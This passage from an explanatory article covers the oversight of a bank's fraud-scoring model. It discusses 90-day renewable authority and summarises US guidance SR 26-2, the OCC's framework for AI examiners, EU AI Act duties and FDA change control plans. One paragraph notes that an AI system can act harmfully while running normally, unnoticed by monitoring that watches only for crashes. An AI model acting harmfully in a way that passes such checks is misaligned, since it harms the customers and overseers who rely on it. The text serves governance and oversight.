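The model's authority lapses after 90 days unless managers renew it, so the model loses that authority if they are too busy to look at the evidence. The record should include the challenger's objections, such as the entry for Christmas, so that anyone considering a renewal in November can see that nobody has tested the model on the month ahead.

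### What regulators require

American regulators have given banks guidance on such decisions since 2011, when they issued SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

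Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they need it urgently, good practice is to tell the people affected about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. This is close to acting within limits, but the regulators set no thresholds and require no particular stages. Their definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, so at an American bank the guidance would cover the fraud score but probably not the old rules the bank would return to if the score failed.

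SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned, and there is no sign that the regulators have issued it since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request about examinations of banks' computer systems, in which the FDIC asks, among other things, how examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from controlled experiments.

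The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the American government's new name for AI. It creates no new duties for banks. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk. In the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In the highest, the system has considerable autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

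Much of the OCC's framework matches the bank's record. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, what it may do, and when people should review or suspend it. For systems with more serious consequences, a bank may also test its arrangements for suspension and recovery. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC also recognises that an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense. A bank that monitored only for crashes and delays would miss these actions.

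The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Providers, who develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. They must also monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. They must also monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider.

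An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. They would cover a model that decided who could have a loan, but probably not the bank's fraud model, because the entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud.

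In the United States, makers of medical devices can get some future updates approved in advance. The maker gives the Food and Drug Administration a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the maker will develop and test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests. Other significant changes need a new review. A hospital still needs to check how an updated device performs there, as the differing alert levels for the Epic sepsis model showed.

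The bank could put a similar arrangement in its contract. The supplier might retrain the model on recent payments every 90 days, and the new version could take over once it had passed the agreed tests while running in the background. If the supplier wanted the model to use a new kind of data, such as customers' locations, the bank would need a new safety case first.
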